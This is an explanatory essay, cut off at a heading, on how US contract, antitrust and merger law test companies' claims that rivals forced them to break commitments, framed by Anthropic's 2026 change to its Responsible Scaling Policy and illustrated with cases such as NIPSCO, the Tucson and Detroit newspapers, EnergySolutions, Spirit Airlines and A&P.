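# How courts and regulators test claims that competition forced a company to abandon a commitment

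## What it means to say that rivals forced a broken promise

On 24 February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public document. The earlier version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. The new version drops that commitment. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

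Companies made this argument long before AI developers existed. Carmakers have cited competition when seeking relief from pollution limits, employers when seeking lower wages, and merging companies when telling antitrust agencies that one of them would otherwise close (the failing-firm defence). US law has several tests for the argument, which developed separately in antitrust, environmental, labour, charity and contract law and differ on what the company must show and who decides. In each field, the company has a commitment (a promise about future conduct), and the dispute is over whether it has an excuse (a reason the law accepts for not meeting the commitment).

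### Three different claims

A company that blames its rivals for a broken promise may mean that it could not keep the promise, that keeping it would have ruined the company, or that keeping it would have left the company behind its competitors. People often confuse these claims, which need different evidence.

A hypothetical dairy promises its town that it will sell milk only in returnable glass bottles for ten years. It sells a million litres a year and makes a profit of $150,000, although glass costs it 10 cents a litre more than cartons would. In the fourth year, a rival starts selling cheap milk in cartons, and the dairy stops using glass.

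A dairy that promised to sell milk in glass bottles might argue that it could not comply because a rival had bought the only bottle works in the region. To test that claim, a court or regulator would need to know whether suppliers elsewhere would have shipped bottles, how soon, and how long the dairy's own stock would have lasted. The dairy's profits are not relevant to this claim. If another dairy nearby still sells milk in glass, the claim is doubtful.

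A claim of ruin can be tested against the company's accounts. If the dairy had to cut its price by 20 cents a litre to keep its customers, its yearly profit of $150,000 would become a loss of $50,000, and with $100,000 in the bank it would run out of money in two years. Anyone checking this would want to see the accounts, the bank's response to a loan request, and some reason to believe the price had to fall by 20 cents rather than 10, since the dairy would still make money after a 10-cent cut.

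The dairy might instead have held its price, lost a fifth of its customers and stayed profitable. In that case, it can claim only that keeping the promise would have put it behind its rival. The relevant evidence is how many customers would have left, and whether they would have left because of the cost of glass or because the rival delivers before breakfast. Even perfect proof would not explain why a smaller market share should release a company from a promise.

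"Could not" is the most attractive of the three claims, and companies tend to make it when they mean one of the others. A New Jersey sign company did this in *Seitz v. Mark-O-Lite*, a case in Open Casebook's *Non Performance without Breach*. The company had agreed to restore a theatre's neon sign for $12,800. Within days its only expert sheet-metal worker went into hospital, and the company pleaded impossibility, although other shops could do the work for $18,000 to $20,000. The judge held that impossibility must be objective ("the thing cannot be done"), not subjective ("I cannot do it"), and awarded the customer the $7,200 difference in price.

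Anthropic's explanation also contains more than one claim. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement that the strictest safeguards "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", but reported that it had introduced the earlier ones at reasonable cost. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, which is closer to a claim about falling behind. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

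### Who can release a company from a commitment

How much a claim about rivals has to prove depends partly on who must accept it, and that varies with the kind of commitment.

| Commitment | Who can release the company |
|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, or an agency to which the legislature has given power to grant exemptions or delays |
| Court order, including a consent decree (a settlement that a court turns into a binding order) | The court that issued it |
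| Contract | The other party, by agreement; failing that, a court that finds a legal excuse |
| Charitable purpose | A court, usually with the state attorney general taking part |
| Unilateral policy (a promise the company published on its own) | The company |

The other party to a contract may agree to change it for reasons that a court would not accept as an excuse for breaking it. CALI's *Official Comments to Article 2* explains the sales article of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute whose rules on the sale of goods nearly every US state has adopted. Under its comment on renegotiated contracts, a market shift that turns a contract into a loss can be a good-faith reason to seek new terms, even where it is no legal excuse for breaking the old ones. So a company under pressure from rivals can ask the people it made the promise to for new terms before it goes to court, and if it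 never asked, it will have to explain why.

A company can change a unilateral policy without any outsider's agreement. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, for example, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up as a check on its commercial interests. The company must publish each change. Anthropic had issued three more versions by the end of May 2026.

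### Five terms

A party that bears the *burden of proof* must prove a fact or lose. In contract cases, the party seeking to be excused bears it. In *Iowa Elec. Light and Power Co. v. Atlas Corp* (1978), the federal court for the Northern District of Iowa required a supplier whose costs had risen to prove every element of its defence. The burden matters most when the facts are unclear, as facts about competition often are. The dairy would lose, for example, if nobody could tell why its customers would have left.

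The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be. In most US civil cases, a party must show that a fact is more likely true than not. For some questions, courts require more, usually "clear and convincing" evidence.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened had the company kept its commitment. For the dairy, this means comparing glass with cartons after the rival arrives, rather than using its position beforehand as the baseline, because the rival would have come anyway. At a price cut of 20 cents, the dairy loses $50,000 a year with glass and earns $50,000 with cartons, so keeping the promise determines whether it fails or survives. At a cut of 30 cents, it loses $150,000 with glass and $50,000 with cartons, so keeping the promise only hastens a failure that the rival's prices would have caused anyway.

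*Self-created hardship* is a difficulty that the party asking to be excused brought on itself. A dairy that paid its savings out to its owners a month before it pleaded poverty created its own hardship. In the Iowa case, the supplier had to show that it "had no part in stimulating that increase" in cost. Under the official comments to the Uniform Commercial Code, which the D.C. Code reprints, a seller also loses the excuse if it helps to bring about the government action that stops it from delivering.

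A *less harmful alternative* is a way to deal with the difficulty that would break less of the commitment. The dairy might have kept glass for doorstep deliveries, or asked the town for an extra year. The Code similarly requires even a seller with a valid excuse to deliver as much as circumstances allow. The New York State Senate's text of *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions* also requires the seller to share the available goods fairly among its customers and warn the buyer in good time.

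### The default rule in contract law

Contract law has the clearest rule on claims that competition forced a company to break a promise. Higher costs or a change in the market alone do not excuse the company from doing what it promised.

Section 261 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts excuses a party from its duty if an event after the signing makes performance "impracticable", the party was not at fault, and both sides had made the contract on the basic assumption that no such event would happen. The excuse still fails if the wording of the contract or the circumstances indicate otherwise. The Restatement is a summary of US contract law, not a statute, but courts often follow it. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code gives sellers of goods much the same excuse and adds one for obeying a government order in good faith.

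Impracticable means less than impossible, but how much less is unclear. The legal scholar Walt pointed out that the Code defines neither "impracticable" nor "basic assumption". The drafters were more definite about markets, writing in comment 4 to section 2-615 that "increased cost alone does not excuse performance" unless an unforeseen event has changed the essential nature of the task. They treated a rising or collapsing market as the kind of risk that a fixed-price contract is meant to cover. But a severe shortage after a war, an embargo or a crop failure may excuse a seller. Under comment 8, a danger that was visible enough at signing counts as part of the bargain and does not excuse performance.

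Posner (1986) explained why the rule makes sense in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co*. In 1978 an Indiana electric utility, NIPSCO, agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years from a mine in Wyoming. The price started at $24 a ton, could rise but not fall below a floor, and had reached $44 by 1985. By then NIPSCO could buy electricity from neighbouring utilities for less than it cost to burn this coal, and the state regulator had told it to buy the cheaper electricity where possible or not expect customers to cover the extra cost. NIPSCO stopped taking the coal and asked a court to excuse it from the contract. A jury awarded the mine's owners $181 million, and the appeals court upheld the award.

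NIPSCO blamed the regulator, but Posner treated the regulator as a stand-in for competition and considered what would have happened in an open market. Rival utilities with cheaper fuel would have undercut NIPSCO. It could not have raised its prices without losing customers, so it would have had to absorb the cost of its expensive coal. NIPSCO took that risk when it signed the contract, which would have given it an advantage over the same rivals had fuel prices risen. Under a fixed-price contract, the seller bears the risk that prices will rise and the buyer bears the risk that they will fall, so a court that excused the buyer when prices fell would remove the protection the seller had bargained for. Posner added that an order to close a plant because of a safety or pollution hazard would have been a valid excuse, since it would have prevented NIPSCO from using the coal rather than just making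 the coal uneconomical.

When a contract does not assign a risk, Posner assigned it to whichever party could better prevent it or insure against it. A farmer whose crop dies of blight usually escapes liability to the grain elevator that had agreed to buy it, because the farmer already had every reason to prevent the blight and the elevator can spread the risk by buying from many farms, few of which will fail in the same year. It is hard to excuse a company for competition on the same grounds, since a company usually knows its own market better than the people it makes promises to and can set its prices, its reserves and the wording of its promise accordingly.

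The defence has failed even when a foreign government subsidised the competition. Gilman (2017), in *Hemlock Semiconductor Operations, LLC v. SolarWorld Industries Sachsen GmbH*, described a German buyer that had agreed to take fixed amounts of polysilicon, the raw material of solar cells, at fixed prices until 2019. For the first few years it paid far less than the market price. Then China began to subsidise its own producers, and the market price fell below the contract price. The companies agreed to a temporary price reduction in 2011 but could not agree on another, and the buyer refused to pay. It owed nearly $800 million. The appeals court found no merit in its defences of impracticability and frustration, according to Justia's *International Trade Opinion Summaries*. The American seller had meanwhile spent more than $4 billion expanding its plants, partly with the buyer's advance payments.

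*Karl Wendt Farm Equipment Co Inc v. International Harvester Co* (Jones, 1991) concerned a company that really was close to ruin. International Harvester was losing more than $2 million a day when the market for farm machinery collapsed. It sold its farm equipment business and abandoned its dealers, among them Wendt, and offered evidence that it might otherwise have gone bankrupt. A jury accepted the excuse, but the appeals court, applying Michigan law, reversed. It relied on the Restatement's commentary, under which "mere market shifts or financial inability" do not usually end a duty, and said the company could instead have ended the dealer agreements by consent and shared the proceeds of the sale. In the court's view, International Harvester was not wholly to blame for the slump but had chosen how to respond to it.

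Judge Ryan's dissent has some force. The company had lost over $2 billion in four years, the slump had bankrupted two major suppliers, and no Michigan case held that economic circumstances could never be bad enough to excuse a broken promise. Ryan thought the jury should decide, as questions of fact, whether these circumstances were bad enough and whether the court's alternative was feasible. The majority and the dissent disagreed about whether a company can win by proving large enough losses, or whether it bears market risk however large the losses, in which case the figures hardly matter.

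In practice, the cost increase has to be extreme to excuse a broken promise. In one of the Michigan cases that Jones relied on, the First World War pushed a builder's costs some 40% above the contract price, and the court did not excuse the builder. A survey of tariff disputes by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025) found only one court that had accepted an argument based on a price increase. In that case, costs had risen by 572%, and the buyer stood to receive an unjustified windfall.

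Although NIPSCO lost the argument, it could stop buying coal if it compensated the mine's owners. The owners had asked for an order requiring it to keep buying, but Posner refused because the coal now cost more to dig than it was worth. Contract law often lets a company choose to break a promise and pay compensation. The payment did not help the miners and shopkeepers of Hanna, Wyoming, who suffered when the mine shut. Posner held that they had no legal interest in the contract because they were not parties to it. Most of the people a company's safety promise is meant to protect are in the same position.

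## The failing-firm defence

In the US, Section 7 of the Clayton Act protects customers by prohibiting any merger that may substantially lessen competition, and the government can ask a court to stop one. The failing-firm defence is an exception to this rule. It is based on the argument that customers are no worse off when a rival takes over factories that would otherwise have shut. The Supreme Court accepted this argument for a shoe manufacturer in 1930 and has since made it hard to use.

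### Two newspapers in Tucson

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969). In 1940, two daily newspapers, the Citizen and the Star, competed vigorously in Tucson, Arizona. The Citizen was the weaker of the two. Its lawyer later told the Court that it had paid no dividends for many years, owed far more than it owned, and could pay its bills only because its shareholders kept giving it money.

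That year the papers signed a joint operating agreement. They kept separate newsrooms, but a company they owned together distributed both papers and sold the advertising, at prices they set jointly. They pooled their profits, divided them by a fixed ratio and promised not to run any competing business in the county. Their combined pre-tax profit rose from $27,531 in 1940 to $1,727,217 in 1964. The Citizen's shareholders bought the Star in 1965. When the government sued, the owners argued that the Citizen had been a failing company when it signed the agreement.

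The Court rejected this argument. It saw no sign that the Citizen's owners had been thinking of closing or selling the paper in 1940, and no evidence that the agreement was "the last straw at which the Citizen grasped". The newspapers also had not shown that the Star was the only available buyer, or that the Citizen had little hope of reorganising in bankruptcy. They had the burden of proof, so the gaps in the evidence counted against them. The lawyer offered the shareholders' contributions as a sign of failure, but they would also fit a paper whose owners meant to keep it going.

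Even if the Citizen was failing in 1940, that would hardly explain why it and the Star were still fixing prices together in 1964, when they earned more than 60 times as much. A decree required the owners to give up the Star and rewrite the agreement between the papers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona amended that decree in *United States v. Citizen Publishing Co* (1970).

### What the company has to prove

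The 2023 Merger Guidelines explain how the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) assess mergers. Section 3.1, in the chapter *Rebuttal Evidence Showing That No Substantial Lessening of Competition Is Threatened*, turns the Tucson ruling into three requirements for the failing-firm defence. After the change of administration, the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told staff in February 2025 that the guidelines remained in effect. Replacing them would probably change little for failing firms, because the requirements come from the Supreme Court. *Epic Fail* (Fishkin, Rafkin and Kuykendall, 2020) described much the same requirements in the 2010 guidelines.

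The company must face a "grave probability of a business failure". The agencies usually want evidence that it will soon be unable to pay its debts, and do not accept falling sales or losses alone. Fishkin and colleagues explained that the agencies also check whether the company could find new customers and whether its managers are running it badly. A dairy that loses $50,000 a year and has $100,000 in the bank probably could not use this defence in its first bad year.

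The company must also have little or no prospect of reorganising under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, which lets a company keep operating while it works out a plan to reduce its debts. It can sometimes get out of its union contracts too. A sound business with too much debt therefore does not qualify, since it could shed the debt and go on competing. The company has to show that it could not cover its running costs even without that debt. The agencies look for real attempts to settle with creditors, and may ask the creditors what concessions they would accept.

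Finally, the buyer must be the only one available after the company has searched in good faith for offers that would do less damage to competition. The agencies count any offer above liquidation value, the most the assets would fetch outside the market. Suppose the dairy's land and tanks would fetch $200,000 from people who do not sell milk. Its main rival offers $600,000 for the business, and a cheesemaker who would keep the dairy open offers $250,000. The dairy cannot use the defence to sell to the rival, and if it turns the cheesemaker down, it can no longer claim to be failing. Selling to the cheesemaker would give the owners $350,000 less than the rival offered, but the town would keep a second dairy.

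The agencies are even more wary when a large company claims that one of its divisions is failing, because the parent can shift costs and revenues between divisions to make one look unviable. They ask for persistently negative cash flow under honest accounting, and for evidence beyond management plans that managers could have written to support the claim.

### A nuclear waste company that was for sale to one buyer

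*United States of America v. Energy Solutions, Inc* (Robinson, 2017) applied the test to a business that had never made an operating profit. Waste Control Specialists (WCS) had opened a disposal site in Texas for low-level radioactive waste in 2012, after spending 17 years and more than $700 million preparing it. Its main rival, EnergySolutions, ran a site in Utah, and these were the only two licensed sites open to commercial waste from 36 states. In November 2015 EnergySolutions agreed to buy WCS for $367 million, which would have given it a monopoly on the more radioactive part of that waste. The Justice Department sued to stop the merger.

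WCS had high fixed costs and a shrinking supply of waste, and it often missed its own forecasts. But it had never defaulted on a debt, and it was still paying bonuses. It had used $41.7 million of an $85 million credit line from its parent, Valhi, and its auditor expected it to be in business a year later. It had also told the federal nuclear regulator that its finances were adequate for a new storage project.

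Valhi's chief executive announced during the trial that Valhi would close WCS if the merger fell through. Robinson gave this no weight. Four days earlier the head of WCS had testified that nobody had made such a decision, and six weeks before the trial Valhi had told investors that waste disposal was "a key element of our long term strategy". Neither company had spoken to the Texas regulator about closing the site, which it would need to do before it could begin to plan a closure.

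Robinson thought the evidence on whether WCS was about to fail was mixed, but did not decide the point because the companies had not shown that EnergySolutions was the only available buyer. In 2014 Valhi's investment banker had approached 14 firms, but Valhi was then mainly looking for someone to take a minority stake. In 2015 Valhi dealt with only one other bidder, which asked for access to company records and a site visit but got no reply. Valhi then told the bidder this was its "last chance" to show interest. Two days later the bidder proposed a way to reach a firm offer within four weeks, but Valhi's board had already agreed to negotiate only with EnergySolutions. The merger agreement then barred WCS from talking to anyone else, so when other companies asked about buying it, neither WCS nor Valhi answered.

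Valhi had also held out for what it considered a fair price and had never calculated the liquidation value. Robinson had some sympathy for Valhi, since few possible buyers of a nuclear waste site would be free of antitrust problems, but blocked the merger in June 2017.

Later events support the ruling. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2017) reported that by August Valhi was actively looking for other buyers. In January, Valhi (2018) announced that it had sold WCS to a company sponsored by affiliates of J.F. Lehman, an investment firm. The buyer paid only by taking on WCS's debts and other liabilities, whereas EnergySolutions had offered $270 million in cash on top of shares and assumed debt. The sale shows that WCS could survive the loss of its preferred deal and that much of what Valhi stood to lose was the higher price, though it does not prove that the same buyer would have come forward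 in 2015.

### How often the defence works

Robinson quoted Areeda and Hovenkamp's view, in their leading antitrust treatise, that the defence "rarely succeeds". Its exact success rate is unknown because the agencies usually do not explain why they close an investigation. Fishkin and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Dechert, cited only two court decisions in which the defence succeeded, both from northern California in 2000 and 2001.

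In a few cases, an agency seems to have accepted the defence. In 2009 the FTC let a Texas hospital keep a rival it had already bought, because the only other potential buyer had looked at the rival's finances and declined. In 2016 the FTC allowed a merger of doctors' practices in St. Cloud, Minnesota, where the seller had lost its last line of credit, but reduced the harm by making the buyer release some doctors from non-compete agreements. In 2020 the Justice Department allowed a dairy company, Prairie Farms, to buy several milk plants from the bankrupt Dean Foods, after concluding that there were no other bidders and the plants would shut. In all three cases, someone outside the company, such as a lender, a potential buyer or a bankruptcy court, had already acted in a way that supported its claim that it was failing.

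A company that really is about to fail must still find the time and money to search widely for buyers, and if it can afford a year of investigation and litigation, it looks as though it is not about to fail. The agencies can speed up the process. In 2010, for example, the FTC let a supermarket chain buy a bankrupt rival immediately and sell the problematic stores later. But the agencies do not relax the requirements in a recession, because they fear that a temporary shock will leave customers with a permanent monopoly.

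### Companies that are only losing ground

A company that is weak but not dying can instead argue that its past sales overstate how much it will compete in future. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974) and allowed a merger of coal producers. The company being sold was highly profitable, but it had little coal left that it had not already promised to customers, so it could not compete for much new business.

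A failing firm concedes that the merger would normally be illegal and asks for an exception. The coal company instead argued that its merger would do little harm, and it could prove this by counting its coal reserves.

Later courts have mostly been skeptical of the argument when companies base it on poor finances. In 1981, a federal appeals court called financial weakness "probably the weakest ground of all for justifying a merger", a line the U.S. Department of Justice put on its slides at the EnergySolutions trial. In 1991, another appeals court said it would accept the argument only in rare cases, where the company could not resolve its weakness by competitive means and that weakness would reduce its market share enough to undermine the government's case. A third, in 2014, called the argument the "Hail-Mary pass of presumptively doomed mergers". EnergySolutions and WCS listed the argument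 before trial and seem to have abandoned it by the end.

Courts have accepted arguments based on a company's weakness when the company could point to a problem more lasting than a run of losses. In 2004 a court refused to block the sale of the coal company Triton, which had high costs, low reserves and no realistic prospect of another buyer. In 2020 another court allowed T-Mobile to buy its rival Sprint, partly because Sprint's poor network drove customers away, which left it without the money to improve the network. Sprint did not claim to be a failing firm, and the conditions that the Justice Department had already negotiated also counted in the merger's favour.

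Fishkin and colleagues advise merging companies to prefer this argument to the failing-firm defence, since it lets them explain why a company is declining as well as how badly. When Boeing bought the declining aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in 1997, FTC commissioner Mary Azcuenaga warned that managers' decisions are not finite in the way coal reserves are, so a company might arrange its own decline to win approval. Fishkin and colleagues dismissed the worry as academic. They doubted that an executive with good financial reasons to rescue a company would instead ruin it for an uncertain chance of antitrust approval.

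### The Detroit newspapers

After the Tucson ruling, Congress passed the Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970, which let the attorney general approve a joint operating agreement if one of the papers was "in probable danger of financial failure". This test was easier to meet than the Supreme Court's. It also meant that a newspaper losing a price war could hope for a partnership with the winner. Events in Detroit in the 1980s suggest that the worry was a practical one.

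The Detroit News and the Detroit Free Press fought a price war for years, keeping newspaper and advertising prices low while both lost money. In 1986 they applied for a joint operating agreement, with the Free Press as the failing paper. An administrative law judge recommended refusing it. The judge thought the papers had run up their losses in a fight for dominance, expecting to get a joint agreement in the end, and could have made money by charging more.

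Attorney General Edwin Meese approved the agreement anyway in 1988. He reasoned that the Free Press could not end its losses by itself, because the News would keep its prices low and take the Free Press's readers and advertisers. In *Michigan Citizens for an Independent Press v. Thornburgh* (1989), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld his decision two to one, largely because it deferred to the attorney general's reading of the Act. The Supreme Court then split evenly, which left the approval in place.

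Meese and the administrative law judge considered different periods. By 1988 the Free Press may well have been trapped in a price war, since a paper that raised its prices alone would have lost ground. But it had helped to start that war, and the prospect of a joint agreement made the war less risky for both papers. Its hardship was partly self-created, which would have counted against it in contract law, where a party at fault cannot plead impracticability. A test based only on a company's present condition ignores the company's part in causing its hardship, and gives its competitors a reason to behave the same way.

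### Deliveroo's brief emergency

Even honest evidence of failure can go out of date quickly. In 2019 Amazon led an investment round in Deliveroo, a British food delivery company, that would give Amazon a 16% stake. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority was still investigating the deal when the Covid-19 pandemic closed many of the restaurants Deliveroo served. Deliveroo told the authority that it would fail without the money. In April 2020 the authority provisionally agreed that Deliveroo would otherwise leave the market, and proposed to approve the investment on that ground.

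By June, Deliveroo's finances had improved, and the authority dropped that finding about ten weeks after its April forecast. It approved the investment in August because it had concluded instead that a 16% stake was unlikely to reduce competition substantially. Amazon would have got its stake on either ground. But if the merger had threatened competition, an early final approval would have harmed customers long after the emergency ended that summer.

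### Spirit Airlines

Strict tests can also err the other way and let a company fail when a merger would have saved it. Many people now say this of Spirit, the budget airline that JetBlue agreed to buy for $3.8 billion in 2022. Spirit's chief executive testified at the trial that the airline would be at risk of shutting down if nobody acquired it, The Points Guy reported. In *United States of America v. JetBlue Airways Corporation* (Young, 2024), the court blocked the merger in January 2024 to protect passengers who relied on Spirit's low fares. Spirit's shares fell 47% on the day of the ruling and were down another 24% the next day, when Bloomberg Law's *Keeping Spirit Cheap for Flyers Threatens to Kill It Altogether* (2024) appeared.

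Spirit Airlines filed for bankruptcy in November 2024 and again in August 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Spirit in the sky*. It went out of business on 2 May 2026 (Catalini, 2026, *Spirit Airlines goes out of business after 34 years, ceases operations immediately*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed the decision to block the merger.

Young did not rule on a failing-firm defence. JetBlue and Spirit argued instead that other airlines could easily take over Spirit's routes, that the government's data was unreliable, and that a larger JetBlue would be good for competition. The failing-firm defence would have been difficult for them because JetBlue was not the only company that had wanted to buy Spirit. Another budget airline, Frontier, had signed a merger agreement with Spirit before JetBlue outbid it. A sale to Frontier might also have raised antitrust problems, but JetBlue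 and Spirit would have had to show that it was no longer possible or would have done as much harm as a sale to JetBlue.

Spirit's poor finances did not settle whether the defence applied. It had lost close to $2 billion since the start of the pandemic and could not predict when it would make a profit again. But it was still flying most of its roughly 200 planes, and it had cut routes and slowed its orders for new aircraft to save money. Competition was also only one of its problems. OPB's *Spirit Airlines ceases operations after escalating financial struggles* (2026) pointed to the cheap basic fares that bigger airlines had introduced in response to Spirit. Young listed growing competition for holiday travellers, along with faulty engines that had grounded 12 planes, a shortage of air traffic controllers in Florida and rising pay for crews.

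Spirit's collapse more than two years later is weak evidence that it met the legal test in January 2024. Aviation Week's *Spirit Airlines Shuts Down After Rescue Talks Collapse* reported that the airline had hoped to leave bankruptcy by early summer 2026. Then the war with Iran, which no judge could have known about at the time of the trial, drove up the price of jet fuel, and talks with the government over a $500 million rescue failed.

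JetBlue's plans for Spirit also matter. JetBlue intended to absorb Spirit's fleet, and Spirit would have stopped competing on price as soon as the merger closed. Blocking the deal kept an independent Spirit in the market for another 27 months. That benefit was probably smaller than it sounds, because Spirit was already abandoning routes, and Young expected JetBlue to need two or three years to convert many of the planes.

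Spirit's employees have a better case against the ruling than its passengers do. About 17,000 people had worked for the airline, and JetBlue would presumably have needed many of them to fly the planes it was buying. Young also accepted that the merged company would probably have put more pressure on the four largest US airlines. But the Clayton Act is about competition, so jobs at Spirit were not a reason to allow the merger.

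## The meeting-competition defence

The meeting-competition defence protects a seller that charges one customer less than others, if it cut that customer's price in good faith to match a rival's offer. The seller does not have to be close to failure to use it. The defence is probably the closest US law comes to accepting the argument that a competitor did it first.

### Why the law accepts this excuse

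Congress passed the Robinson-Patman Act in 1936 because it feared that chain stores and other big buyers were using their power over suppliers to drive out small shops. Section 2(a) prohibits a seller from charging two buyers different prices for goods of the same grade and quality if the difference is likely to harm competition. The typical victim is a small shop that pays its supplier more than a nearby chain store does. A large seller can also hurt its own rivals by charging some customers low prices until a smaller competitor closes.

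A seller may defend a price difference by proving that one customer costs less to supply, or by relying on section 2(b), which protects a lower price "made in good faith to meet an equally low price of a competitor". The seller has the burden of proof, according to the statute's text on GovInfo. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled that this was a complete defence, so a seller that proves good faith escapes liability even if the small shops suffer.

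The Court reasoned in 1951 that a seller might have to match a rival's offer to a large customer "as a matter of business survival". In practice, sellers need only show that a rival was offering a customer a better price, not that they would otherwise have failed. This is a claim about falling behind, which contract law would reject. Antitrust law is more generous because it is meant to encourage sellers to compete on price, and they do so when they match a rival's discount. That justification does not apply to a company that copies a rival's pollution.

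### Checking what the customer says

A customer who wants a discount has a reason to exaggerate what other sellers have offered. In *Federal Trade Commission v. A. E. Staley Manufacturing Co* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FTC's finding that Staley, a manufacturer, had not acted in good faith. Staley had cut prices after hearing from salesmen, brokers and buyers that its competitors were charging less, and had made no effort to verify the reports or find out whether the informants were reliable.

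The Court required a seller to show facts that would lead "a reasonable and prudent person" to believe that its price matched a competitor's, but not to prove that it did. In a companion case, the Court also rejected the defence of a seller whose witnesses had no personal knowledge of the sales and assumed that competition justified the discounts.

A law journal comment, *Resolving the Conflict Between the Sherman Act and the Robinson-Patman Act* (1979), listed several kinds of evidence that had satisfied the FTC or the courts. Some sellers had checked the customer's report against market conditions, or had heard similar reports from more than one buyer. Others had refused the discount at first and cut their prices only after they lost sales. Waiting to lose sales is expensive, but the losses are good evidence because a customer who was bluffing would probably have stayed.

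### The gypsum makers' phone calls

The most direct way to check a rival's price is to ask the rival. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the government prosecuted several major makers of gypsum board, and some of their officials, for conspiring to fix prices. The manufacturers had been phoning one another to ask what price the other was currently offering a particular customer. They said they did this so they could use the meeting-competition defence if accused of price discrimination.

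Such calls can also keep prices high. When a few companies sell identical goods, a company that openly cuts its price gains little, because its rivals quickly match the cut and they all sell about as much as before for less money. A secret discount to one customer can undermine high prices, but a phone call between sellers reveals the discount. The Justice Department had warned that such exchanges could easily turn into agreements.

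But some case law supported the manufacturers. In 1925 the Supreme Court had let cement makers share information about their customers to protect themselves from fraud. When it condemned an exchange of prices in *United States v. Container Corp* (1969), it distinguished the cement case because the need to prevent fraud had been a "controlling circumstance" there. Some lower courts concluded that the need to comply with the Robinson-Patman Act was also a controlling circumstance. In 1971 one of them tolerated calls between gypsum board makers that had tried and failed to check a price in other ways. Three later decisions, about oil companies in gasoline price wars, did not require sellers to try other ways first.

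At the gypsum makers' trial, the judge told the jurors that price checks made in good faith to comply with the Act would not by themselves prove a conspiracy. But the judge also told them that if the checks had the effect of fixing prices, they had to presume that the defendants intended that effect. The jury convicted the gypsum makers.

The appeals court reversed the convictions and offered sellers a narrow exemption. A seller could phone a rival if its only purpose was to comply with the Robinson-Patman Act, it had tried every other reasonable check, and it had independent reasons to doubt the customer. The conversation also had to be limited to one price and one buyer.

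The Supreme Court refused to exempt even these calls from antitrust law, because the defence required only a good-faith belief about the rival's price, not certainty. Courts would continue to scrutinise the calls closely, whatever reason the companies gave.

The manufacturers' convictions still did not stand. The Court held that intent is part of a criminal antitrust offence, so the judge should have let the jury decide what the defendants intended. The judge had also met the foreman alone after about a week of deliberations, and the foreman may have left thinking the judge wanted a verdict one way or the other. The jury convicted the next morning. The Court therefore did not find that these companies had fixed prices, but its ruling meant that future sellers could not rely on the exemption.

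Some calls remained legal, but the law journal comment predicted that in markets with few sellers, courts would presume that exchanging current prices kept them stable. The companies would then have to show that the exchange had helped competition or at least had not harmed it. Few companies would want to take that risk to justify a discount to one customer.

### How much a seller needs to know

Under *Staley*, a seller must investigate what its rival is offering, but under *Gypsum*, it cannot safely ask the rival. The customer also knows what the rival offered, but may prefer not to say. The dairy company Borden faced this problem in *Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Co. v. FTC* (1979), which FindLaw reproduces.

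In 1965 the supermarket chain A&P wanted cheaper own-label milk for more than 200 stores in and around Chicago. Borden, its longtime supplier, offered terms that it said would save A&P $410,000 a year. A&P asked other dairies for offers, and Bowman proposed terms worth about $737,000. A&P's buyer then told Borden that it was "not even in the ball park" and that an improvement of $50,000 "would not be a drop in the bucket", but would not give details.

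Borden had just spent more than $5 million on a new dairy plant and would struggle to keep it busy without A&P. It doubled its offer to $820,000 in savings, explaining that it was trying to meet Bowman's bid. The new offer beat that bid by about $83,000 a year, and A&P knew this when it accepted.

The FTC brought its case against A&P for knowingly receiving an illegal discount from its supplier, Borden. The Supreme Court ruled that A&P was not liable because Borden had a valid meeting-competition defence. Borden had asked A&P for details of the rival offer from Bowman, and A&P had refused. Asking Bowman directly would have risked breaking antitrust law under *Gypsum*, decided the year before. Borden's mistaken belief that it was only meeting Bowman's offer was therefore reasonable.

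Justices White and Marshall thought the Court should have sent the case back to the FTC, which had never decided whether Borden had a defence. Marshall also objected that Congress had meant to restrain powerful buyers like A&P. The ruling let A&P benefit from a mistake it could have corrected with one sentence, but the Court feared that if buyers had to reveal competing bids, sellers would know more about each other's prices and compete less. The Court left open whether a buyer that lied about a bid, rather than keeping quiet, could be liable.

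The Court resolved this dilemma by requiring less of sellers. This seems fair to Borden, which had no other option, but others may be harmed by a seller's honest mistake. Shops that competed with A&P faced a rival that got its milk for less than Bowman had offered.

### Matching but not beating

Borden's mistake mattered because the defence allows a seller to match a rival's price but not to knowingly beat it, a rule lawyers call "meet, not beat". A seller that undercuts its rival by accident keeps the defence if it reasonably believed it was only matching the rival's price. OpenAI's safety policy sets a stricter limit, since any safeguards OpenAI relaxes because of a rival must stay stronger than the rival's.

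The rule limits the defence to what its purpose requires. A seller that wants to keep a customer from leaving for a lower price needs only to match that price, and any further cut is an attack on the rival. The law journal comment criticised the rule because a company that offers a discount need not worry that a competitor will deliberately undercut it and rely on the defence. This makes the market more predictable for sellers and weakens the pressure to lower prices.

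The rule is also an imperfect limit on price cuts. Bowman could have tried to match Borden's second offer and made the same mistake, so a series of honest errors could have taken the price well below anything a seller had set out to match. And since only deliberate undercutting forfeits the defence, a seller may prefer not to know its rival's exact price. The duty to investigate reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it, because a seller can still investigate less thoroughly.

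### Responding to the rival

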